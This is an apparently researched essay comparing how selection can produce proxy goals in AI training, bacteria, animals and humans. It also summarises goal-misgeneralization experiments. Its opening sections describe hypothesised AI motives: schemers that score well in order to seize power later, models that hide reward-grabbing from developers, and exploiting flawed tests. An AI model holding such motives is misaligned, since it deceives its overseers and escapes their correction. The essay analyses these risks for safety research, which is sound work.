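Unlike an animal, a trained network may come to understand the process that is shaping it. In 2025 the AI safety researchers Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model to predict what motives this could produce. In the model, a cognitive pattern is some part of a network's processing that influences its actions. Those actions affect the score, the score changes the network's weights, and the new weights determine whether the pattern still has influence once the network is in use. The patterns most likely to keep their influence are those whose actions do the most to cause that outcome.

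A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of motive that can each produce the best training behavior. A fitness-seeker wants to score well, or something else closely tied to being selected, for its own sake. A schemer scores well in order to gain power in the long run. A kludge is a collection of narrower drives, such as flattering users and writing code that passes only the known tests, that together happen to produce the best training behavior.

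At their best, all three motives produce the same behavior in training, so the covariance between motive and reinforcement is zero. Selection on behavior therefore can't favor one over another, just as it couldn't distinguish the sweetness-seekers from the nourishment-seekers. Which motive training installs then depends on other things, such as which is simplest or appeared first. But the motives lead to very different behavior after training. A kludge is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently, while a capable schemer would try to take power when it could.

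Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), by Mallen, argues that a single goal that applies everywhere has an advantage over a kludge, because training strengthens it in more situations. A schemer also has such a goal, but it must keep checking whether scoring well still serves its long-term plans. Training never uses that check, so the check might fade, leaving a fitness-seeker. This is a plausibility argument, and Mallen says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise.

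Fitness-seekers also differ among themselves. Some want reward for the whole episode, meaning all the actions that share a reward. Others care only about the return on the current action:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ is the next one, and γ is a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, and the two motives produce the same behavior. They can produce different behavior if an overseer also grades each step separately. A step that lowers its own grade to improve an earlier step's grade might raise the total for the episode, but training would weaken the tendency to take that step.

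Even return isn't exactly what training selects for. Some training methods limit how much one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20 percent. Suppose a return of 1 is enough to reach that limit. A safe action that always returns 1 gets the full increase every time. A gamble that returns 10 one time in five has twice the expected return but gets the full increase only one time in five. A network that maximized expected return would take the gamble, so training would reinforce it less than a network that took the safe action.

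Developers are also part of the selection process. If they notice a model grabbing reward and retrain it until the behavior stops, they may remove the motive or favor a model that will give up reward to avoid being noticed. Redwood Research uses the term "influence-seeker" for a model that wants above all to keep its influence over behavior, and considers it about as plausible as a reward-seeker. Both are idealized types, and Redwood expects real motives to be mixed.

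### A race between general and local skills

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to examine when training would produce reward-seeking. The model divides a network's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about how to get reward and those that rely on task-specific skills. Each kind of attempt has a success rate that improves with practice, and training makes the more successful kind more common.

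Suppose 1 percent of attempts involve reward-seeking and succeed 60 percent of the time, while the others succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training changes how common each kind is in proportion to its success, the odds of reward-seeking grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and it becomes the majority after 26 rounds. But if task-specific skill raises the other attempts to the same success rate after ten rounds, reward-seeking stops growing at about 6 percent. It becomes the majority only if its initial advantage lasts long enough or its success rate improves faster than that of the other attempts.

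When a model trains on many environments, what it learns in one can transfer to others. Reasoning about the grader may help with almost any graded task, while a trick for one kind of puzzle may help with few others. In the toy model, adding environments makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as the task-specific skills. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs, and the relationship is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

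The toy model assumes much of what it would need to show. It treats the two kinds of skill as completely separate, which its author calls probably unrealistic, although reward-seeking would win more easily if it could benefit from task-specific skill. Readers objected that reward-seeking that draws on task-specific skill might not be worth learning, since the network could improve that skill instead. They also pointed out that other abilities generalize, such as arithmetic, so varied training might favor ordinary competence just as much. The author proposes using small language models to measure the size of the initial advantage, the speed of learning and the amount of transfer.

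### True target, proxy or grading signal

A training score can be high for work that fails the user, whereas natural selection has no separate grader that can make a mistake, because fitness means leaving more descendants. Suppose one model pursues the user's real aim and solves 80 of 100 tasks, while another pursues the score, solves the same 80, and passes 10 more by exploiting flawed tests. Selection then favors the second model by 90 to 80.

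Fixing the tests removes this advantage but doesn't favor the model that pursues the user's aim. Both models now score 80, so the outcome depends on which motive is simpler, is more common at the start or takes less compute to run. In inoculation prompting, the prompt instructs the model during training to exploit the tests. An obedient model then also scores 90, without having the score as its goal.

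The economic models predict that an agent will have the true target as its sole goal only if it already understands how its actions lead to that target. If it lacks that understanding and results are slow or rare, they predict that it will pursue a proxy, which will work well as long as conditions stay close to those it was selected under. For networks, a narrow range of tasks favors a collection of local proxies, because task-specific skills can catch up before anything general spreads. A network is more likely to pursue the grading signal when it can work out how its work is graded, when thinking about grading raises its score, and when the habit transfers across many tasks.

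All these predictions concern the goals an agent has when selection ends. The follow-up to the behavioral selection model says that its biggest omission is what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives, which might matter more than anything in training. It also says that much of human motivation comes from culture rather than selection in the ancestral environment, and predicts the same for AI systems once they can remember, communicate with one another and influence their own learning.

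## Studies of living organisms, including human beings

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* is the best organism for checking whether living things pursue proxies, because biologists have measured what it steers toward, how much information it uses on the way, and when getting there helps it outgrow its rivals.

### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

E. coli swims by spinning thin filaments called flagella. When all of them turn counterclockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a fairly straight run. When some reverse, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles, then runs again in a new and largely random direction. Biologists call movement guided by chemicals chemotaxis.

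The cell is too small to reliably compare the concentrations of a chemical at its two ends, so it compares the current concentration with the recent one. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reviews how this works. When receptors on the cell's surface bind the chemical, the activity of an enzyme called CheA falls. CheA promotes tumbling, so a cell swimming toward more of the chemical tumbles later. Slower enzymes then adjust the receptors until CheA's activity returns to its usual level. This takes around ten seconds, so CheA's activity depends on whether the concentration has recently risen or fallen, and a high but steady concentration has no lasting effect.

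The cell drifts up the gradient without determining which direction is up, because runs that happen to go up last longer than the others.

This counts as optimizing under Flint's definition, since a cell that drifts off course will start climbing again from wherever it is. It is also retargetable. Colin and colleagues note that the receptors are separate from the machinery that controls the motors, so a lineage can probably change where its cells head by gaining or losing a receptor, without changing the rest.

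### Attraction without nourishment

In the 1960s many biologists thought that bacteria sensed the energy they got from a chemical, which would have been a fairly close proxy for fitness. Julius Adler tested this idea in *Chemoreceptors in Bacteria* (1969), which Lecuit reproduces in the student lecture *Chemotaxis 1*. Adler filled a thin glass tube with a chemical, pushed it into a drop of fluid containing E. coli, and counted the bacteria inside the tube after an hour.

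Glucose attracted as many as 187,000 bacteria. Gluconate attracted none, although the bacteria grow about as fast on it as on glucose. They also ignored glycerol and pyruvate, both of which they can live on. Serine, an amino acid that E. coli converts into pyruvate, attracted 194,000. If the bacteria had been sensing the products of their food, or the energy from it, pyruvate should have attracted them too.

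Adler also found that a mutant strain lacking all three enzymes needed to digest the sugar galactose still swam strongly toward it. Other mutants had lost their attraction to a particular chemical but still digested it normally. Adler concluded that the bacteria detect the chemicals themselves, and that being able to use a chemical is neither necessary nor sufficient for being attracted to it.

Attraction can still carry information about food value. In *Relation between chemotaxis and consumption of amino acids in bacteria*, Yang, Pollard and colleagues measured E. coli's response to all 20 standard amino acids and, for 19 of them, how much the bacteria consumed. Seven strongly attracted the bacteria, which efficiently used six of those and one other. Across the 19, knowing whether an amino acid is a strong attractant provides 0.47 of a possible 0.95 bits of information about whether E.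 coli uses it efficiently. The stronger attractants also tended to disappear from the fluid sooner.

The same team found no such relationship in *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium attracted to 18 of the 20 amino acids. Even in *E. coli*, the relationship seems limited to amino acids. Keegstra, Carrara and Stocker (2022), in *The ecological roles of bacterial chemotaxis*, plotted measurements from the 1970s and found no clear link between how well a sugar supports growth and how strongly it attracts the bacteria.

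A poor food may still signal that something useful is nearby. Colin and colleagues suggest that *B. subtilis* follows amino acids to plant roots or decaying matter. It also swims toward ethanol at concentrations that slow its growth, perhaps because the microbes it preys on produce ethanol. So even if a chemical is useless or harmful in a laboratory tube, attraction to it may not lower fitness in the soil. Testing that requires measuring growth in realistic surroundings.

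### A hundredth of a bit per second

Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, point out that the mutual information between the concentration changes a bacterium experiences and the way it swims is above zero even for a cell that ignores the chemical completely. The cell's own swimming causes the changes, since the concentration rises whenever it happens to swim up the gradient. Mutual information is the obvious measure of how much information the cell uses, but only the part that runs from concentration to behavior can help it climb the gradient, so they measure the directed information each way.

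To measure how much information the cell takes in, the team stuck hundreds of bacteria to glass, so that their responses couldn't alter what they sensed, and changed the concentration around them in small steps. The team used fluorescent proteins to measure CheA's response in each cell. They also measured the random fluctuations in CheA in cells at a constant concentration, and tracked free-swimming cells to learn what changes in concentration they normally meet.

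The information rate was 0.22 bits per second times the square of the gradient's steepness. If the concentration takes 5 millimeters to grow by a factor of 2.7, the steepness is 0.2 per millimeter and the cell gets only 0.009 bits per second. Someone who asked once a second whether the concentration was rising, and got the right answer 56 percent of the time, would receive about 0.01 bits per second.

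Mattingly and colleagues also derived how fast a cell can climb a gradient at a given information rate. The maximum speed rises with the square root of the rate, so doubling the speed requires four times the information rate. In the gradient just described, a typical cell could climb at no more than about 6 percent of its swimming speed. Real cells climbed at about 4 percent, and across all the gradients tested they reached 66 percent of the limit.

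The chemical in those experiments was α-methyl-aspartate, which resembles the amino acid aspartate but is essentially useless to E. coli as food. The 66 percent therefore measures how efficiently the cells used their information to steer toward a proxy, and it would be the same whether or not the proxy led them to food.

Later work examined why the cells get so little information. Molecules reach the cell's surface at random moments, which limits how much information any detector of that size could obtain. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2024), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, calculated this limit and found that the cells capture only about 1 percent of the available information in very shallow gradients, mostly because of noise in their own signaling, and about 10 percent in steeper ones. The motors don't seem to be the bottleneck, since *Quantification of Information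 Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) finds that in weak gradients they can transmit considerably more information than the receptors supply.

The biophysicist Robert Endres doubts that wasting 99 percent of the information makes E. coli bad at navigating. In simulations described in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026), an ideal cell that used all the available information climbed only a few times faster. *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (Endres, 2026) gives a reason. Noise makes some runs too short and others too long, and in a shallow gradient these errors cancel in the average drift. Errors do not cancel this way in the slime mold *Dictyostelium*, which compares concentrations across its much larger body and chooses a direction, so noise sends it the wrong way.

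This argument assumes shallow gradients and independent noise, and it can't hold for unlimited noise. Cells that already climb at 66 percent of the maximum speed could lose a little over half of their information before the square-root limit forced them to slow down. But other work also supports the general point that information and performance don't always rise and fall together. *A behavior-environment information loop drives sensory navigation* (2026) estimated information flows from swimming paths alone and again found about 0.01 bits per second. Cells with quite different balances between the two directed flows performed about equally well.

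### When climbing pays

Keegstra and colleagues describe an experiment that measured success by growth. Researchers grew normal E. coli together with a mutant that could neither swim nor follow gradients. The swimming and sensing equipment takes up 2 to 4 percent of a normal cell's protein, protein that the mutant could use for growth instead. In well-mixed fluid, where there was no gradient to follow, the mutant outgrew the normal cells on every food tested.

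The researchers then added a bead that slowly leaked amino acids. Normal cells now won, but only if the food in the surrounding fluid was poor. If the food was good enough for the cells to double in less than about 70 minutes, the mutant still won, so the normal cells' attraction to amino acids hindered them more than it helped.

Normal cells keep building flagella even in the rich conditions where they lost. Keegstra and colleagues suggest that in nature this might prepare them for food running out, or that the amino acids lead to better places to live. Both explanations are plausible, but one could explain almost any apparent waste this way, so they need tests in conditions closer to those in a gut.

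### Better than the real thing

Animals with brains can also respond to a cue without regard to what it stands for. In the 1940s the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen studied newly hatched herring gulls, which peck at the red spot on a parent's yellow bill to get food. He showed chicks cardboard and plaster models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands near its tip, which looked nothing like a gull to a human, got about 26 percent more pecks than a lifelike model of a gull's head. Tinbergen called such exaggerated cues supernormal stimuli. He also described an oystercatcher, a shorebird, that tried to sit on a giant artificial egg instead of its own.

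The biologist Carel ten Cate found in 2009 that Tinbergen had adjusted some of his early gull data, the counts for spot color, to make up for a flaw in the experiment's design. A new experiment without the flaw supported the adjusted result. The gull experiments measured preference, not fitness. A chick in a nest never meets a striped rod, so its strong response to one doesn't reduce its fitness.

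In *Beetles on the Bottle* (1983), Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported seeing males of a large brown beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, trying to mate with discarded beer bottles in Western Australia. The bottles were brown and shiny, with rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light much as a female's wing covers do. Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, and two attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males fly to the bottles in all. None left until the researchers removed it, including one that ants were biting. A wine bottle of a different brown, without the bumps, attracted no males.

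Six beetles are enough to show that the mistake happens, but too few to show how many matings the species loses because of it. Gwynne and Rentz also didn't count the males that found females.

Aquatic insects provide a better test because researchers have manipulated the cue itself. Mayflies and many other insects that lay eggs in water find it by the horizontally polarized light its surface reflects. Asphalt, glass and dark paint polarize light the same way, and mayflies sometimes lay eggs on dry roads, where the eggs die. In *Reducing the Maladaptive Attractiveness of Solar Panels to Polarotactic Insects* (2010), Gábor Horváth and colleagues offered wild insects a choice of surfaces. Water typically polarizes 30 to 70 percent of the light it reflects, whereas a solar panel at the right angle polarizes nearly all of it. Mayflies and several kinds of fly tried to lay eggs over the panels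 more often than over less polarizing surfaces, including water. Dividing the panels with thin white lines, which don't polarize light, made them 10 to 26 times less attractive.

The panels resemble the faulty scores in the earlier hiring example because they polarize light more strongly than any real body of water. An insect that accepted only the degree of polarization typical of water would avoid them, but the insects' ancestors probably met few surfaces that exceeded it, so an upper limit would have been of little use to them.

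Sea turtles hatch at night and crawl toward the lowest, brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. Lamps behind the beach can lead them inland. Michele Thums and colleagues (2016), in *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit*, tested whether light also affects hatchlings that have reached the water. They attached tiny acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and tracked them with a grid of underwater receivers. Half swam on nights with an artificial light and half without. With the light on, 88 percent of the paths headed toward it, and the hatchlings stayed in the area for an average of 19.5 minutes instead of 15.8. Shallow water near the shore is full of predators, so the delay probably kills some hatchlings, but the experiment didn't measure deaths.

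### Evolutionary traps

Biologists call these situations evolutionary traps. An environmental change separates a cue from the benefit it used to signal, and animals keep following the cue. *Evolution of the polycrisis* gives another example, seabirds that can't tell the cues of marine plastic from those of plankton. When the mistake is about where to live, the usual term is an ecological trap, which *Evaluating the metapopulation consequences of ecological traps* (Hale, Treml and Swearer, 2015) defines as harmful habitat selection caused by environmental change.

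*A Framework for Understanding Ecological Traps* (Robertson and Hutto, 2006) describes how a change can create a trap by making a bad site more attractive, by making an attractive site worse without changing how it looks, or by doing both. A solar panel is a bad site with a strong cue. When a farmer starts mowing a meadow during the nesting season, the meadow still looks good to a bird but becomes a bad place to nest. The trap is severe if animals prefer the worse site and weaker if they merely fail to avoid it.

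Animals may use a bad site even when it isn't a trap. Weaker birds, for example, may recognize good habitat but nest in poor habitat because stronger birds have taken the rest. Robertson and Hutto therefore require evidence that the animals prefer the bad site, or at least like it as much as the alternative, and that they do worse there. When they applied these criteria to the published literature, they found only a few solid cases and concluded that traps are either rare or hard to detect. Ten years later, Robin Hale and Stephen Swearer reviewed the field in *Ecological traps: current evidence and future directions*. Most studies had compared a few sites close together, which provides little evidence about whether a trap shrinks a whole population.

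Hale, Treml and Swearer used a computer model of connected populations to study that question. Traps did the most harm when they made up a large part of the available habitat, greatly reduced fitness and were highly attractive. Even an attractive trap that kills the animals that enter it may leave the population almost unchanged if few animals encounter it.

Nobody knows what share of cues fail when the environment changes. Published studies are a poor basis for an estimate because researchers look for traps where something has visibly gone wrong, such as a beetle trying to mate with a beer bottle, and don't write papers about a beetle that finds a female next to a road. To estimate the rate, someone would have to list the cues a species relies on before a change and then check all of them afterward. The known cases show that organisms can reliably follow a cue while losing fitness, but not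 that this is the usual result of a new environment.

Traps also aren't always permanent. Ermine moths fly toward lamps and often die there. For a study published in 2016, Florian Altermatt and Dieter Ebert collected caterpillars from places with bright or dark night skies, raised them all under the same conditions, and released about 1,000 adults in a dark enclosure with a light. Moths from the bright places flew to the light roughly 30 percent less often. The difference is evidently inherited, and the most likely explanation is that lamps had killed the moths most strongly drawn to them. Once a proxy starts to fail, selection can weaken the response to it, as long as some individuals respond less than others.

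### When someone else exploits the cue

A solar panel gains nothing by attracting mayflies, but some other cues fail because another organism benefits from producing them. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that a single mechanism, which they call proxy failure, explains many such failures in biology, the brain and human institutions. Someone who can't observe a goal directly has to choose among competitors by an imperfect measure of it, which puts the competitors under pressure to raise the measure in whatever way is easiest. That tends to weaken the measure's connection to the goal. The dead rats of the title come from colonial Hanoi, where the government paid a bounty for rat tails and people responded by breeding rats.

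Biological examples of proxies include the peacock's tail, which peahens may use to judge a male's quality, and the race among newborn marsupials to reach a teat. A marsupial mother can bear more young than she has teats, and the ones that reach a teat first survive. This favors newborns that are good at reaching a teat, which isn't quite the same as being healthy.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published the article with about twenty commentaries. One of them denies that the peacock's tail and the marsupial race are failures, and proposes warning colors and the cues by which fathers recognize their own young as better examples. Part of this disagreement is about what the proxy is for. If a peahen's goal is to have healthy chicks, an extravagant tail that no longer indicates health is a failed proxy, but if her goal is to have sons that other females will choose, the tail works as long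 as they like it. Nothing in the selection process shows which of these was the goal, so an observer has to pick one before calling the result a failure.

The commentary also stresses that a signal can stay informative under heavy pressure if it is hard to fake. Another commentary makes a similar point about the rules of thumb people use to make decisions. These also rest on proxies, but those proxies stay informative, perhaps because nobody involved has opposing interests.

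### Wealth, status and family size

Humans understand how reproduction works, so they could in principle pursue fitness directly. Yet people in rich countries have far fewer children than they could raise.

Pursuing wealth and status may once have helped people reproduce. *Disentangling wealth effects on fertility in 64 low- and middle-income countries* reports that in small-scale societies, richer and higher-ranking people, especially men, often had more children. There were many exceptions, particularly where people had been drawn into a market economy.

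Having fewer children doesn't always reduce fitness, because children compete for food and care. *Ultimate Context of the Termination of Parental Investment* describes !Kung mothers in the Kalahari who carry a child for longer where there are more predators, and so have the next one later. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses church records of three generations of Finns from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Among landless families, but not landowning ones, each additional child contributed less to the mother's long-run reproductive success, because fewer of the children in large families survived to have children of their own.

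In modern societies, parents who concentrate their money and attention on two children might end up with more great-grandchildren than parents of five. *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* notes that many evolutionary demographers have argued that low fertility could be adaptive in this way.

Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested the idea in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness in a modern post-industrial society* (2012). They followed about 14,000 people born in the Swedish city of Uppsala between 1915 and 1929, and their descendants, over four generations. National registers supplied data on births, school marks, education and income.

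The descendants of people who had fewer children were more successful, as measured by those records, and the advantage was largest in families that were already well off. But those descendants didn't have enough children to make up for there being fewer of them. The number of children a person had strongly predicted the number of later descendants. An earlier study of men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and colleagues covered a shorter period and likewise found that the men with the most children had the most grandchildren.

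Neither study could assign family sizes at random. Parents who choose small families may differ in other ways, and may pass on a preference for small families, so it is hard to say how much of the descendants' success came from having fewer siblings. This problem matters less for the number of descendants, because small families so clearly had fewer.

The short period studied is a more serious limitation. In the betting model of fitness, a lineage's long-run growth depends heavily on its worst years, but twentieth-century Sweden had no famine and fought no war. If wealthy families are much more likely to survive a disaster, data from four peaceful generations wouldn't reveal it. Wealth may provide this advantage, but nobody has shown that the effect is large enough to reverse the Swedish result.

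*The cultural evolution of fertility decline* compares evolutionary researchers' explanations for the decline. In one, called adaptive lag, selection gave people a desire for sex rather than a tendency to choose the best family size, and that desire was enough until contraception separated sex from reproduction. In another, parents invest in skills because modern labor markets reward them, with no obvious point where investing more stops being worthwhile. Both explanations treat low fertility as not adaptive, with people still optimizing, but for things that used to lead to larger families.

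According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, researchers who study behavior and fitness studied industrial societies less than small-scale ones, perhaps partly because they tended to assume that people in industrial societies don't maximize fitness.

### Disagreements about definitions

Writers on AI risk often use this history to warn that training an AI system for some goal might produce a system that pursues something else, just as millions of years of selection for fitness produced a species that invented condoms. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares claims that people don't literally optimize for genetic fitness and regularly give it up for other things they value. He also claims that if an AI system cared about what is good only in the way that people care about fitness, the future it produced wouldn't be especially good. He expects more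 disagreement about the second claim.

The first claim is hard to dispute, because a man whose overriding aim was to spread his genes would go to great trouble to donate sperm, and very few men do. The other side mostly questions whether this counts as a failure.

In *Evolution Solved Alignment* (2023), Jacob Cannell argues that human evolution is not an example of failed alignment. There are more than 8 billion people and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees. Measured by copies made, the human brain is one of natural selection's greatest successes, and whatever people may want, their behavior has been extremely good for their genes.

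Soares and Cannell can accept the same facts about births and still reach opposite conclusions, because any measure of optimization needs a default, as the taco example showed, and they choose different ones. Cannell compares humans with a typical large ape, and by that standard humans have done very well. Soares compares them with what people could achieve if fitness were their aim. If every couple raised four children who did the same, the population would double each generation and grow about a thousandfold in ten generations. No resource could support that for long, but people who stop at one or two children usually do so for reasons unrelated to such a limit. Cannell's numbers show that a proxy can serve the true target well for a very long time, but they don't show that people pursue the target or what people will do as their options increase.

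In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), Kaj Sotala argues that selection never favored fitness as such. It favored particular traits in particular places, such as a taste for sweet food, and fitness only measures how strongly it favored them. On this view, people haven't departed from what selection favored. They still like sugar and sex and still love their children, which suggests that the traits selection produced have largely persisted in a changed world.

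The Price equation supports the first half of this argument, since it describes the spread of traits and uses fitness only as a weight. But calling the trait the target doesn't change any prediction. People will buy the same food whether we say they kept their taste for sugar or failed to pursue nourishment. Sotala's wording emphasizes how stable the traits are, while Soares's emphasizes that their consequences have changed. A designer who cares about consequences needs to know about that change, even if every trait that training produced remains.

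Johnston holds that influence matters more than fitness. The small, prosperous Swedish families may have gained influence even though they left fewer descendants, because those descendants had more education and higher incomes, and so presumably more say in what happened around them. A teacher or an inventor without children can also shape later generations. The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison, but whether low-fertility groups keep their influence as their numbers shrink is a factual question, and four generations are too few to settle it.

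### Disagreements about facts

Quintin Pope's objection is largely about how brains develop. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues that selection shaped the genome, which specifies a learning process and some of what that process finds rewarding. Each person then learns most of their values in a single lifetime. A modern adult is therefore more like a new network trained from the beginning on different data than a trained network moved to an unfamiliar setting. Gradient descent, unlike selection, directly adjusts the weights that produce a network's behavior.

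The speed of fertility decline is good evidence for part of this. South Korea's total fertility rate fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to 0.72 in 2023, low enough to make each generation about a third the size of the one before. Genes can't have changed much that quickly, so nearly all of the decline must come from what people learned and the conditions they faced. Other preferences depend much less on learning. Newborns respond with pleasure to sugar before they could have learned anything about food.

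Pope's argument weakens the comparison between evolution and the training of networks, but it doesn't change the main finding about organisms. If selection built the learning process, it also determined which things are rewarding, and sweetness, comfort and approval are all proxies. Bacteria are a simpler example, since they learn almost nothing and still swim toward galactose that they can't digest.

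Whether the gap between human aims and fitness will keep growing is also a factual question. When sex reliably led to children, a separate wish for children had little effect on how many someone had, so selection for it was weak. Contraception made that wish matter more. Suppose half of a population wants children for their own sake and averages 2.2 each, while the other half averages 1.6. If children always shared their parents' preference, the first group would make up 83 percent of the population after five generations. Real inheritance is much looser, and culture can change faster than genes. But the economists Jason Collins and Lionel Page argued in 2019 that inherited differences in fertility are large enough to push birth rates back up over time. If they are right, people will come to want descendants more directly, because the old proxies no longer produce enough of them.

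## Controlled experiments on what trained networks pursue

When a proxy and the true target lead to the same actions, we can't tell from an agent's behavior which one it is pursuing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same policies are optimal for both in all the conditions that occur in training. An agent trained in such an environment may pursue the wrong goal elsewhere without losing any of its abilities.

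In most of the experiments in this section, researchers train a network while proxy and target agree, then change the conditions so that the two require different actions, and see which one the network's behavior follows. Solar panels accidentally created the same kind of mismatch for mayflies, but with a network, researchers can choose the proxy, repeat the training as often as they like, and examine its internal workings.

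Evan Hubinger and colleagues stated the underlying hypothesis in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They suggested that training might produce a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some objective, and that this objective might match the training objective only in the training environment.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the first experiments in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, but its position was random in the test levels. The trained agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.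 The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's abilities carry over to the new conditions but the intended goal does not.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1 percent of them. A program that only moved right, jumping at random, got the coin in 55.5 percent, because the coin is often in its path. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent did slightly better only because it avoided monsters and pits. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

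Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, an agent that acts as if the coin were invisible. Their trained agent missed the coin less often than this baseline did, so the coin may have weakly influenced its behavior.

They also trained agents with the coin moved in some levels. Moving it in 2 percent of the training levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more reduced it further. As the Price equation implies, selection can favor coin-seeking over running right only if the two earn different rewards in some levels.

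Armstrong and colleagues corrected the goal without using any rewards from the new levels. Their company's proprietary algorithm compared images from 50 test levels with the training levels and produced two candidate goals, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two pictures. This choice supplied one bit of information, which was enough only because the algorithm had already narrowed the possible goals to two. After more training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.7 percent of levels.

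### What the coin agent had learned

The agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level rather than just going right. To check, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

The agent's network also has a part called the critic, which predicts future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic predicted the most reward when the agent was next to the wall, and having a coin in view made no clear difference. The designers had rewarded the agent for getting the coin, and the agent had learned to go right, so the critic's predictions matched neither. Even a network's own reward predictions can be a poor guide to what it will do.

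In another of their games, the proxy was a step on the way to the target. Keys opened chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that collected every key did well. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of its own keys that the game displays in a corner. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were easier to learn from because they gave more frequent feedback. Robson gives the same explanation for why animals value food.

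### Which goal wins when training doesn't decide

When the training conditions fit several goals equally well, the goal a network pursues depends on the network and its history. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, following color instead of shape. Neither choice was a mistake, since nothing in training indicated which feature mattered.

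Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency. Their agents usually followed shape more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence and the color black had the weakest. The two studies used different objects, so it is too general to say that networks prefer either color or shape.

Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or first one kind and then another, and tested them on every pair from a set of 24 objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent, even though training had never required them to choose between objects. The researchers fitted a score for each object, and in 90 percent of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

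Agents' preferences also depended on their training history. Agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second goal that lacked them. If the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less than if they had shared none. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history using a model with only a few variables, but it could not be predicted from the most recent reward alone.

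A designer may not know which proxy to guard against. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reduces goal misgeneralization without this knowledge by selecting training levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it falls far short of the best possible reward. An agent has high regret on levels where it runs past the coin, so training concentrates on those levels. The method can help only if some available levels separate the proxy from the target.

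### Editing the cheese inside a network

These tests show where an agent goes but not whether anything inside it represents a destination. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from Langosco's team that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

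The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner separated at some square. The network reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close. A prediction of its choice based on three distances was right 82 percent of the time.

The researchers found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in those channels with activity recorded in another maze. The network's preferred move at the crucial square changed in 40 percent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11 percent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced behavior mostly through the information they carried about the cheese's position.

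Next, they changed a single number, one of 32,768 at that stage of the network, to mark a place where there was no cheese. The network often went there instead of to the real cheese, which a memorized route to the corner couldn't explain. This is retargetability in Flint's sense, since a tiny internal change gives the system a new destination.

The control was only partial, and places far from the usual path to the top-right corner were harder to target. When the researchers edited one channel, the network's average probability of taking each step toward the chosen place was 0.65, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.70. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese. The network has a representation of the cheese that steers it. It also tends to go to the corner, and this tendency may or may not involve a represented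 goal.

### Agents that had the information they needed

An agent can also pursue the wrong goal even when it has enough information to notice the mistake. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in the right order. In training, an expert partner visited them correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that used a wrong order. The agent followed the new partner and kept losing points, even though it could observe its past rewards.

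When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck and did nothing coherent, which they count as a failure of ability, not of goals. This failure did less damage, because an agent that stands still scores about zero, while one that competently follows a bad guide scores well below zero.

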